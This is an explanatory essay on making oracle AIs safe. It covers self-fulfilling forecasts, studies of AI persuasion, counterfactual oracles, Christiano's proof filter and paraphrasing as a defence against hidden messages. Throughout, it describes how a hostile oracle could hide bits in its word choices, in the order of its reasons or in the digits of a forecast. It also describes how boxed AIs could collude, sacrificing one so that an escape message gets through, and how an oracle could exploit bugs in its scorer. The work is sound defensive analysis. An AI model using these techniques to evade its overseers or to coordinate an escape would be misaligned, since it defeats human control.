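The first row is top answer preserving and the other two are not. In this example, a row meets this condition when the tip adds less than the one-point gap between the best stock and the second best. If the tip adds more, the oracle can choose between stocks for reasons of its own without losing reward. In the last row, every tip makes itself true, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to be accurate.

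The same tip can therefore be safe for one investor and unsafe for another. Someone who privately buys $1,000 of shares in a large company will hardly move the price, while a fund that buys millions, or a newspaper that prints the tip, might move it a lot. The investor can't check the condition directly, because the gap between A and B is part of what they are trying to find out. All they can do is keep the tip's effect small by buying little and telling nobody.

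Comparing the oracle's chosen research team with a random rival has a similar weakness. If people know which team the oracle picked, that team may attract better staff and kinder reviewers. The funder could reduce this bias by giving both teams the same money and not telling them or the judges which team the oracle picked.

The most dangerous questions are those whose answers can make an unlikely event likely. For example, a regulator might ask which of 32 banks will fail first. The answer carries only five bits, but if it leaks, customers may rush to withdraw their money from the named bank, and even a sound bank could fail. The oracle would then have chosen which bank failed, and its prediction would count as correct.

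### Does a shorter text persuade less?

The early writers on oracles worried most about persuasion, and recent experiments give some idea of how much limiting length reduces it. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comprised three studies with 76,977 adults in the UK. Chatbots tried to move participants towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, averaging nine minutes. Some instead read a fixed 200-word persuasive message written by the same kind of model.

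Conversation was more persuasive than the fixed message, moving people 2.94 points further (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points further (52%) with GPT-4.5. A single 200-word message therefore achieved about 70% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and 66% with GPT-4.5. These results support the old advice against long conversations, but they also suggest that following it would leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

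Conversation had no clear advantage in two other experiments. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 American adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Compared with no message, a chatbot that wrote more than 1,200 words on average raised their intention to take a stool test by about 14 points out of 100, and a single AI-written message raised it by about 13. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant, but the trial was too imprecise to establish that they work equally well.

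*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. In one, 336 people had a conversation with the AI and 364 read a single message tailored to their belief. The message reduced belief about as much as the conversation. In the other, an instruction to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, but the effect persisted. The experimenters planned groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. Shortening may have reduced the effect less here than in the political studies because these messages answered each person's own reasons, whereas the 200-word political message was the same for everyone.

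*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests the tightest limit on length. It compares chatbots with elite competitive debaters on ten UK policy questions. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and was more persuasive than the debaters, even after they had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool built around it. When the experimenters held the AI to human speed and length, about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with the coached debaters.

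The restricted AI wrote about 350 words in a typical conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted one. Its text was more than 80% shorter, but its persuasive effect was only about 30% smaller than the unrestricted AI's, which was nearly 14 points. The experimenters changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. The number of factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups in these studies it predicted persuasion very closely. Hackenburg and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2025, when each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Capping claims might therefore work better than capping words, since a long answer with two facts may well persuade less than a short one with ten.

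Checking that the claims are true would not be enough. In the 2025 studies, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so most of its influence didn't depend on falsehoods. Readers were also bad at spotting falsehoods. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt it had lied to them. Hiding personal details from the AI would help only a little, since personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average in the 2025 studies.

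Delay might do more to reduce this influence. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. When the 2026 researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the unrestricted AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Operators who wait before acting on an answer would probably be less influenced by it, as long as they don't reread it.

Opinions also don't reliably predict what people will do, and releasing an AI is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much different AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they changed their behaviour. Prompts that made the AI use more information raised support for a petition more than other prompts did, but got no more people to sign it. In a second study, that strategy was the least effective at getting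 signatures. A cap on factual claims could therefore make an oracle worse at changing its operators' opinions without making it much worse at getting them to act.

All of these texts are far longer than a low-bandwidth oracle's answers. By the count used above, even 55 words carry more than 1,000 bits, and none of the experiments tested a bare "yes" or a number. The closest test was in Costello and colleagues' study, where one group's AI still said that the conspiracy theory was false but was instructed not to use facts or arguments. This was the only change that greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that an AI's verdict is much less persuasive without reasons. But the people in that study already believed the conspiracy theory. Operators usually consult an oracle because they have no firm view, and they may follow a one-word answer without being persuaded if its earlier answers have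 been good.

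## Can a long answer be made safe by how it is rewarded or selected?

Keeping answers short makes an oracle safer, but it excludes most of what a very capable oracle could tell people. Two early schemes were meant to make long answers safe. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke described alongside the low-bandwidth design, earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. In his LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010) proposed a filter that would let people read the answer but give the AI no control over which of the many correct answers they received.

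### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Suppose a health ministry asks a counterfactual oracle how many people will catch flu next winter. The oracle writes a forecast, and a random process that the oracle can't influence determines whether anyone reads it. Usually the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before reading the forecast. Perhaps one time in a hundred, there is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, and nobody ever reads the forecast. Instead, an automated system stores it, waits for the winter to end, compares it with the official count and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

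The oracle doesn't know in advance which of these will happen. If people are going to read the forecast, the reward will be zero whatever it contains. If nobody is going to read it, any attempt at persuasion is wasted. The oracle therefore does best by always giving the forecast that would be most accurate if nobody read it. The reward is:

R = I_E S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure event, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity the operators asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S(F, o) is the answer's accuracy score.

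This argument applies to answers of any length, because the operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. For example, they could ask what percentage of people will catch flu in each of 1,000 towns, to one decimal place. Each figure has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits, so the whole answer carries about 10,000 bits, compared with five for a choice from a list of 32.

The operators can only ask questions whose answers the automated system can score. If they ask whether a new treatment will work, they must be willing to test it after an erasure, even though they never saw the oracle's advice. Otherwise there is no result to compare with the answer. An essay or a design would be much harder to score than a number, so the long answers that suit this oracle best are long lists of forecasts.

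### Why the best answer is an honest estimate

The scoring rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a company's profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and the oracle loses one point for each unit of error. Every forecast from 4 to 8 has an average error of 2, so the oracle could give any of them without lowering its expected reward, and its choice could carry a message.

A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score when the answer equals the expected value of F, which is 6 in this case. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard recipe for making such rules:

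S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

The function g can be any smooth curve that always bends upwards, and g′(o) is its slope at o. The score is the height, at F, of the tangent to the curve at o. Because the tangent is straight, its average height over all possible values of F is its height at the expected value of F. The curve lies above each tangent except at the point of contact, so the average score is highest when o equals the expected value.

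The simplest example is g(o) = o², which has a slope of 2o:

S_g(F, o) = o² + (F − o) × 2o = 2Fo − o² = F² − (F − o)²

When nobody reads its answer, the oracle can't affect F², so it can only minimize the squared error, (F − o)². For the company above, a forecast of 6 scores 36 on average, while forecasts of 4 and 8 each score 32.

Let p be the probability of erasure, and let m be the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The expected reward for answering o is then p(2mo − o²). Its slope, p(2m − 2o), is zero when o = m, so the best answer is m, however rare erasures are.

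The probability of erasure, p, affects how much reward the oracle expects to lose by giving an answer o that differs from its best forecast m. The expected loss is p(o − m)². If the operators erase one answer in a hundred and the oracle shifts its forecast by 0.005 to encode a digit, it loses 0.00000025. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this if reward is its only goal. But an oracle with even a slight preference for anything else could encode messages in the last digits of its forecasts while losing almost no reward.

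The same method works for asking which outcome is most likely. The oracle names one outcome and its probability, o, and the operators use a function g that also increases with o. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning an election. With g(o) = o², naming a candidate and stating their true chance earns an average score of 0.25, 0.09 or 0.04 respectively, so the oracle does best by naming the favourite and saying 50%.

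### When a forecast changes the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle by having it forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people read it, the forecast partly fulfils itself, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast.

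The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on these fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts never did, because it was still predicting the profit each company would have made if nobody had read the forecast.

Take a company that would make 6. The oracle forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would not have been right either, since it would have raised the profit again:

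| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

A forecast x comes true if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would forecast 10.5 and be exactly right, although the forecast itself would have caused 4.5 of that profit. The counterfactual oracle's public forecasts are too low for every company that would make a profit, and their typical (root mean square) error across all 26 companies is about 4.4.

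Whether that is a defect depends on the question. A ministry deciding whether to vaccinate wants to know how bad the flu would be without a warning, which is close to what the counterfactual oracle predicts. An investor trading after the forecast comes out would rather know that the profit will be 7.8. The investor could work this out from the 70% and 60% rule, but real markets have no such rule.

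The counterfactual design matters most when several forecasts could each come true, as with the banks that might fail because a leaked prediction named them. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts could choose any of these, but the counterfactual oracle has to predict what would happen if nobody heard its answer.

The experiment provides good evidence that the arithmetic works, but little evidence about safety. The network received only a company's number and had no model of its readers, so it could not have tried to manipulate them.

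### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the two designs, suggested that a hostile oracle might defeat this one by answering every question with the same escape message. Sooner or later someone would read the message and release the oracle, which could then take the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward covers only one episode, which ends before anyone reads the message. The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the operators give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can limit the goal to one episode and train the oracle accordingly.

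That reply has the same weakness here as for the low-bandwidth oracle, because training may produce a system with aims beyond the current episode. The consequences are worse here. A low-bandwidth oracle with such aims can still choose only from its short list, but a counterfactual oracle could write 10,000 bits of its own choosing, and the operators would read them 99 times out of 100.

Another reader pointed out that an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about other oracles. If it decides to send an escape message, similar oracles have probably decided the same. One of them may already have escaped, and may free this oracle in the moments before its shutdown. The oracle's answer can make it think an earlier escape is more likely, even though the answer can't cause one.

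Rare erasures make this problem worse. Suppose a perfect forecast and an escape each earn a reward of 1, and the operators erase one answer in a thousand. Accuracy then adds at most 0.001 to the oracle's average reward. The oracle would prefer to send the escape message if it thought this would raise the chance of rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points. More frequent erasures would give it a stronger reason to be accurate, but the operators would lose more answers.

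The operators will also be tempted to ask again after an erasure, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If the first oracle predicts that the operators will ask a second one, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Its forecast will then depend on the influence that the design was supposed to remove.

A reader of *Oracle paper* asked why the oracle couldn't assume that all its future answers would also be erased, so that asking again would be harmless. Armstrong replied that this would make every answer depend on a very strange world. With an erasure rate of 1%, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million, and by then the person asking would probably be acting oddly out of frustration. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer, which weakens the incentive to be accurate.

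A ban on repeated questions may be hard to enforce. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that operators might ask the same question in different words, and that answers to different questions can be logically connected. For example, if an erasure hides the answer to "Will this bank survive the year?", a published answer to "Who will run this bank in December?" would mostly reveal it.

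Rubi and Johannes also describe a problem that a careful operator can't solve alone. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own forecast, but it accounts for people seeing the other oracle's forecast.

Two oracles could still give a self-fulfilling forecast for the company that would make 6. Suppose investors act on the average of the forecasts they can see. If the first oracle's forecast is hidden, they see only the second oracle's forecast, b, so the first oracle predicts 4.2 + 0.6b. The second oracle likewise predicts 4.2 + 0.6a, where a is the first oracle's forecast. The only solution is a = b = 10.5. Each oracle ignores its own influence, as intended, but together they give the self-fulfilling answer that each would have avoided alone. If several forecasts could be self-fulfilling,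 the two oracles might settle on any of them.

One possible remedy is to ask the oracle what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes note that such a world might be too different from ours to be useful, and that nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it, since the operators can never observe the result. They also suggest asking what would happen if people saw a forecast from a simple, fixed program instead. If that program always said 5, the oracle would predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2 for the company above. This question stays close to the real world and leaves the oracle no self-fulfilling forecasts to choose between, provided it has no control over the simple program.

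Training may also fail to produce an oracle that ignores its own influence. Most systems learn from historical data that their own forecasts did not affect. An oracle that predicts what would happen without its forecast and one that accounts for its own influence would both fit such data perfectly, and would behave differently only once people started reading their answers. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores all the effects of its answers would be ideal for safety, but that training is unlikely to produce one by default.

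Training only on erased answers avoids part of this problem, because the oracle then learns from cases in which nobody actually read its answer. But it is slow. If an oracle needs 5,000 scored forecasts to become accurate, and the operators erase one answer in a hundred, they have to ask 500,000 questions. Training on historical data first and then on erased answers would probably be more practical.

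The automated scoring system also has to be secure. Only this system reads an erased answer, and it controls the reward, so an oracle that found a bug in it could give itself a perfect score. A program that accepts one number and compares it with another gives an oracle few opportunities to do this, far fewer than a program that graded essays would.

### Christiano's filter

Christiano imagined the AI as a genie in a bottle, far cleverer than all human scientists combined and determined to destroy civilisation. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it can't affect ours. The genie wants to be released more than anything else, and the owner can conjure new genies at will. For a real AI, Christiano suggested a goal such as getting someone to press a reward button before anyone presses a punishment button. Such a goal should be much easier to specify than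 a full set of human values.

The scheme applies to problems whose solutions a program can check. Christiano's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in 2010. The simplest filter, which would release any valid proof, could still let through a hidden message. If a proof has 1,000 places where the writer can choose between two equally good symbols or orderings, those choices can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 210 characters of text.

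A commenter called jimrandomh explained that the proof checker would catch false information, so the danger was correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano aimed to remove all those other degrees of freedom.

The filter therefore reports only whether it received a valid proof, not the proof itself. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the timing carries no information. The operators then release the AI if it succeeded and destroy it if it failed. The AI can't make the filter report a success without supplying a valid proof. It can cheat only by withholding a proof it could have found, in which case the operators destroy it.

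The operators can recover a whole proof by asking a series of these questions, each to a new AI. They first ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits long, and so on until an AI succeeds. Then they work out the proof's bits one at a time. Suppose that the only valid proofs are 0110, 0111, 1010 and 11001:

| Can you find a proof that is … | Filter's report |
|---|---|
| 1 bit long? 2 bits? 3 bits? | No, three times |
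| 4 bits long? | Yes |
| 4 bits long and starts with 0? | Yes |
| 4 bits long and starts with 00? | No, so it starts with 01 |
| 4 bits long and starts with 010? | No, so it starts with 011 |
| 0110? | Yes |

The operators end up with 0110, which comes first alphabetically among the shortest proofs. Even if 11001 contained a harmful message, no AI could have proposed it. Eight yes-or-no reports could carry eight bits, but the AIs choose none of them if each supplies a proof whenever it can, because the list of valid proofs then determines every report.

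This only prevents the AI from picking a harmful solution when many harmless ones exist. Christiano acknowledged that it would not help if, say, almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

Some commenters doubted that the filter could be secure against an AI much cleverer than the filter's designers. One argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable proof checker impossible. Others replied that the theorem concerns statements that have no proof, while a checker only has to test whether each step of a given proof follows the rules. They were right, and such a checker can be a short program. Ordinary bugs are a more realistic worry. One commenter estimated that very good software has about one error per 10,000 lines, so a 500-line checker would have roughly a 5% chance of containing one.

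### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

The method above takes about two questions per bit, so a trillion-bit proof would need about two trillion questions. Christiano estimated that about 80 would be enough. The operators can find the proof's length by halving the range of possible lengths each time, which takes about 40 questions because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

The other 40 questions narrow the proofs of that length down to one. The operators invent random tests, each of which about half of all possible proofs will pass. One test might be whether the bits in 50 randomly chosen positions include an even number of ones. About N/2^k of N proofs will pass k tests, so ten tests would reduce 1,024 proofs to about one.

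The operators don't know N, but the number of tests they need can't be more than the length of the proof in bits. They can therefore find that number by repeatedly halving the range, each time asking a new AI whether it can find a proof that passes a given number of tests. When only one proof is left, the filter releases it in full. If two are left, the last AI has one bit of choice.

The faster method is much more vulnerable to a single dishonest AI. Suppose there are 2^1000 proofs of the right length, so the operators need about 1,000 tests. If the AI that faces 512 tests withholds its proof, the search will settle on 511 tests, and about 2^489 proofs will still pass. The last AI can choose any of them, which lets it send 489 bits, enough for just over 100 characters of text. With the slower method, a single lie during the search for a ten-million-bit proof can lead to only about ten million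 different results, or 23 bits.

### Why the filter fails

An AI has to supply a proof to get a "yes", but it can produce a "no" by doing nothing. In the example with four valid proofs, suppose the AI asked for a four-bit proof withholds it. The next AI finds 11001, the only five-bit proof. Even if every later AI does its honest best, the operators will end up with 11001 and its harmful message, so only one AI out of ten has to sacrifice itself.

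The AIs would not need to communicate to arrange this. One commenter in the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* suggested that they could all aim for an obvious target, such as the first proof in alphabetical order that contains a harmful message. Yudkowsky argued that AIs in similar situations could predict one another's decisions and coordinate in this way even if their goals differed.

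Christiano replied that no AI would make the sacrifice, because each wants its own release above all and another AI's escape would come too late to help it. jimrandomh agreed, and contrasted this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other. Here, an AI that withholds a proof gets its worst outcome whatever the others do, so the others have nothing to offer it.

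Two later objections persuaded Christiano that this was wrong. A commenter called cousin_it argued that an AI that seriously considers many possible worlds outside its box can behave strangely, including by conspiring with other AIs. It might work out from its own program that its operators probably run many boxed AIs, and then act as a member of that group. Another commenter doubted that any real AI could deduce so much from its own code without unlimited time and memory.

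In April 2012 Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, suggested a reason an AI might make the sacrifice even if it cared only about its own goals. The objection rests on a puzzle Dai had posed in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, the paperclip AI controls a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit is even, the staple AI controls one that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

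Before either AI has calculated the digit, both would gain by agreeing that whichever of them gets control will hand it to the other. Each would exchange a 50% chance of 10^10 of what it wants for a 50% chance of 10^20. The paperclip AI then finds that the digit is odd. The puzzle is whether it should keep the agreement even though it will now get no paperclips by doing so.

Christiano's AIs face a similar choice. In the honest version of the example, five of the eight fail because no proof fits their question, and the operators destroy them. An AI that hasn't started looking for a proof doesn't know whether it will be one of the five. If an escaped AI could restore the others and press their reward buttons, all the AIs would benefit from agreeing in advance to withhold their proofs whenever this helps the harmful one get out. An AI that later finds a proof has to decide whether to honour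 an agreement it would have made before it knew whether it would succeed.

Christiano had tried to prevent this kind of repayment by giving the AI a goal that depends only on which button someone presses first, so that a later reward would be worthless to it. That would work if the operators could be sure the AI had exactly this goal, but jimrandomh, despite defending Christiano's logic, thought they probably couldn't. An AI that took over the world might also undo its punishment in a way the operators hadn't foreseen.

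The discussion of Dai's puzzle didn't settle whether the paperclip AI should keep its agreement. One participant first argued that it should keep control, then changed position several times and ended up unsure. Christiano replied to Dai that "This scheme doesn't work", and added a similar note to the original post. Nobody had proved that the AIs would coordinate, but the scheme's safety depended on a proof that they wouldn't.

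If the AIs coordinate, the filter adds no protection beyond checking that the proof is valid. They can steer the slow search to any valid proof they can find, just as a single AI could give the operators any valid proof it found if they asked it for one.

One commenter proposed asking for a solution together with a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both and release only the solution. This would prevent an AI from steering the operators towards a longer solution, though it could still choose among solutions of the same length. Christiano objected that even an AI that can find a solution will usually be unable to prove that it is the shortest.

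A simpler remedy is to ask only questions that have a single correct answer. For example, operators could ask for the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. The answer is almost 1,000 bits long, but a program can check it by division, and no other answer would pass. However many AIs collude, they can only supply the answer or withhold it, which is one bit of choice. But most useful questions have many good answers, so operators need some other way to remove the AI's choices, such as having a trusted model paraphrase what it wrote.

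## What changes when a trusted system rewrites, edits or replaces an answer?

A trusted model can reduce an oracle's control over its answer without shortening the answer. Paraphrasing keeps the content, editing changes only the parts the trusted model finds fault with, and deferral replaces the whole answer.

Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle which of eight compounds to test first, and the oracle replies with a full page that names a compound and gives six reasons for choosing it. In 40 places on the page, two wordings would serve equally well, such as "large" and "big", or "is able to" and "can". An oracle that wanted to hide a message could use one wording in each pair to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The page would then carry 40 hidden bits, enough for eight characters of plain text. The six reasons can come in 720 different orders, which could carry another 9.5 bits, while the choice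 of compound carries only 3 bits.

If the trusted model restates the page and makes the 40 choices of wording itself, it removes those 40 bits. If it also puts the reasons in a fixed order, such as safety first and cost second, it removes the 9.5 bits too. The 3 bits remain, because a faithful paraphrase must recommend the same compound. It will also repeat any false claims on the page, such as that compound 5 is safe to heat.

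An editor works differently. Suppose it finds fault with two sentences, which contain 5 of the 40 places, and rewrites only those:

| What the oracle chose | Original | After paraphrasing | After light editing | After deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording in 40 places | 40 bits | 0 | 35 bits | 0 |
| Order of the six reasons | 9.5 bits | 0 | 9.5 bits | 0 |
| Which compound to recommend | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits, unless the editor overrules it | 0 |
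| A false claim | Present | Present | Present, unless the editor spots it | Gone |

Light editing is therefore better than paraphrasing at removing bad advice, but worse at removing hidden messages. Operators who worry about both can have the trusted model edit the answer and then paraphrase the result.

Experiments on AI control, the study of how to use models that may be hostile, support both rewriting and editing. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) found that paraphrasing limited the hidden messages tested to about three bits per kilobyte of text, or roughly nine bits for a page of 3,000 characters. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues) found that having a weaker trusted model edit an untrusted model's code worked substantially better than simple alternatives.

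### Changing the words is not enough

A rewriter removes a hidden message only if its choice of words doesn't depend on the oracle's. Suppose the oracle hides a message in 40 choices between "large" and "big". If the rewriter swapped each word for the other, the message would survive, because a reader who knew about the swaps could reverse them. Choosing each word by coin toss would remove the message, even though about half of the words would stay the same.

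Partial rewriting gives results in between:

| What the program does | Share of the 40 words that change | Hidden bits that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves every word alone | 0% | 40 |
| Tosses a coin in one place in ten | 5% | 29 |
| Tosses a coin in half of the places | 25% | 7.5 |
| Tosses a coin in nine places in ten | 45% | 0.3 |
| Tosses a coin in every place | 50% | 0 |
| Swaps every word for its partner | 100% | 40 |

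The last column is 40 × (1 − H(p)), where p is the share of words that change and H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p). H(p) measures how uncertain a reader is about whether a given word has changed. The figures are upper limits, which an oracle could approach only by spreading its message over many pages with an error-correcting code.

Unlike coin flips, a trusted language model's choices may be influenced by the text it is rewriting. If a formal original leads it to write formally, some of the oracle's choices get through in a different form. One remedy is to have the trusted model list the original's claims in a standard format, then have a second copy of the model write a new answer from the list without seeing the original.

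It also matters which model does the rewriting. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, then had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They threw out paraphrases that mentioned the animal or strayed from the original meaning, and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

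The fresh copy picked up the preference. Compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal, it named dolphins as its favourite 19 percentage points more often, and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was two or three points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls. The effect for dolphins was almost as strong (18 points) when every sentence in the training data said something unpleasant about dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the finding with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers.

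The preference must have come from the model that chose the words, since the sentences gave no reason to like dolphins. Asking an untrusted model to paraphrase its own answers would therefore be a mistake, at least if anyone might later train an AI on them. The experiment gives little evidence about human readers, who don't learn from text in this way. Gisler and colleagues also used the same model as teacher and student, so it is unclear how much of one model's influence would survive paraphrasing by another.

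### The prisoners and the warden

Computer security researchers have studied rewriting as a defence since the 1980s. Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, who will put the prisoners in solitary confinement if any letter seems to be in code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

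Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, explain that Simmons used this story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor would report how many missiles a site had, but not where they were. Each country had to make sure the other's sensors sent nothing else.

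The sensors had to attach extra bits to each report to prove that it was genuine. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes how a sender could use some of these bits for a hidden message without changing the visible report. With 20 bits, a forger would have about one chance in a million of guessing them. If the sender used 10 of them to hide a message, the forger's chance would rise to one in 1,024. The host country might never notice, because under reasonable conditions detecting the hidden message would be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

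The host could not solve this by rewriting the reports, because an altered report would fail the check. Operators of an oracle have more freedom to rewrite its answers, because their readers want to know which compound to test and seldom need proof that they are reading the oracle's exact words.

A passive warden only reads the letters and raises the alarm, while an active warden changes them. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) gives statistical analysis of network traffic as an example of a passive method. People who search an oracle's answers for signs of a code are also passive wardens, but a trusted paraphraser is an active one.

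American postal censors were active wardens during the Second World War. Anderson reports in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that they deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in the post and replaced loose stamps. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

The two correspondents had presumably agreed on different meanings for the two words. The censor disrupted their code without even knowing it existed. This is a major advantage of an active warden, and it matters more now that some methods of hiding messages are provably undetectable. But the reply shows that a receiver may notice the damage and ask for the message again, so operators would be wise not to pass such questions back to the oracle.

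Anderson and Petitcolas say an active warden can block hidden messages completely if the warden understands the communication as well as the two correspondents do and the content separates cleanly from the choices that don't affect it. The warden can then replace all of those choices with random ones. The amount of information hidden in the wording can't exceed the difference between the amount needed to reproduce the exact text and the amount needed to reproduce only its meaning.

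Synonyms meet both conditions fairly well, since any fluent model can swap "is able to" and "can" without changing the meaning, but other choices don't. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story that hides a message in the places it mentions and their order. A good author could make the places so important to the story that changing them would mean writing a new plot. If the author picks five towns in order from a list of 50, the choice carries almost 28 bits.

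Practical advice from an oracle can contain similar choices. A plan for making a drug might use five materials in a particular order. A paraphraser can't replace one material with another without changing the plan, so even a perfect paraphraser would leave those choices in place, just as it leaves the choice of compound.

When a warden can't cleanly separate content from spare choices, it can still slow a hidden channel by adding errors. How well this works depends partly on whether the sender and receiver share a secret key. A key lets them agree on where to hide each bit, so the warden doesn't know which places to alter.

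Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, proved that for channels without one, the number of errors needed to wreck the channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text or image that carries the message. If 100 errors are enough when there are 10,000 places to hide bits, about 1,000 would be enough with a million places, so the share the warden has to alter falls from 1% to 0.1%.

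This result is reassuring if the oracle has had no chance to agree on a key with anyone outside, but less so if the receiver is a later copy of the same oracle, which might be able to work out the same key independently. The result concerns random errors, so it applies to paraphrasing only by analogy.

### How much change will readers accept?

An active warden could stop every hidden message by replacing each letter with a blank page, but the letters would then be useless, so what matters is how much the warden can change while keeping them useful. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) uses the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that users still find acceptable but that hidden messages do not survive.

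How much a warden can change without doing damage depends on what people are sending. A warden can change the colours in a photograph slightly at random, and nobody will see the difference. Random changes to internet traffic would break it, because computers expect each packet of data to follow strict rules. But the rules also specify what every part of a packet means, so a warden can tell which parts make no difference and overwrite them, for example by setting bits reserved for future use to zero.

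Fisk and colleagues built a warden of this kind for a network firewall and concluded that it could eliminate certain hidden channels in internet traffic. They could not offer the same assurance for photographs, because the limit there depends on what people can see. On its Los Alamos National Laboratory page, the team describes the aim as removing "extraneous or ambiguous information" while preserving the message users meant to send.

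In the same tradition, Babcock and colleagues suggested that operators add noise to an AI's outputs. They were worried about messages hidden in images, and about staff who might do something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a cable, without understanding its significance. Noise works well for images but badly for text, because randomly changing letters produces spelling mistakes, and randomly changing digits could turn a dose of 15 milligrams into 75. Paraphrasing is in effect noise that changes only the wording.

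Even paraphrasing reduces accuracy. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) found that heavier paraphrasing disrupted more hidden signals but also lost details, while signals carried by the meaning of a text survived. The details may be the most valuable part of an oracle's answer. Paraphrasing "heat to 62 °C for nine minutes" as "warm gently" would remove about a dozen bits of information and make the recipe useless.

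Operators can reduce this conflict by making an oracle's answer more like a packet and less like a photograph. The laboratory could have the oracle fill in a form with three parts:

- the number of the compound, from one to eight
- three reasons, from a list of 20 that the laboratory wrote in advance
- its confidence, to the nearest 10%

There are 8 × 1,140 × 11 = 100,320 ways to fill in this form, so it carries fewer than 17 bits. The trusted model can then use it to write the scientists a full-page explanation in ordinary prose, and the trusted model makes every choice that isn't on the form. The drawback is that the oracle can't give a reason nobody thought to list.

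### The interpreter AI of 2012

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered something close to a trusted paraphraser: an "interpreter AI" between the oracle and its readers. They saw no gain in security because the interpreter would have to be a complex AI itself, leaving the operators with two complex systems to worry about.

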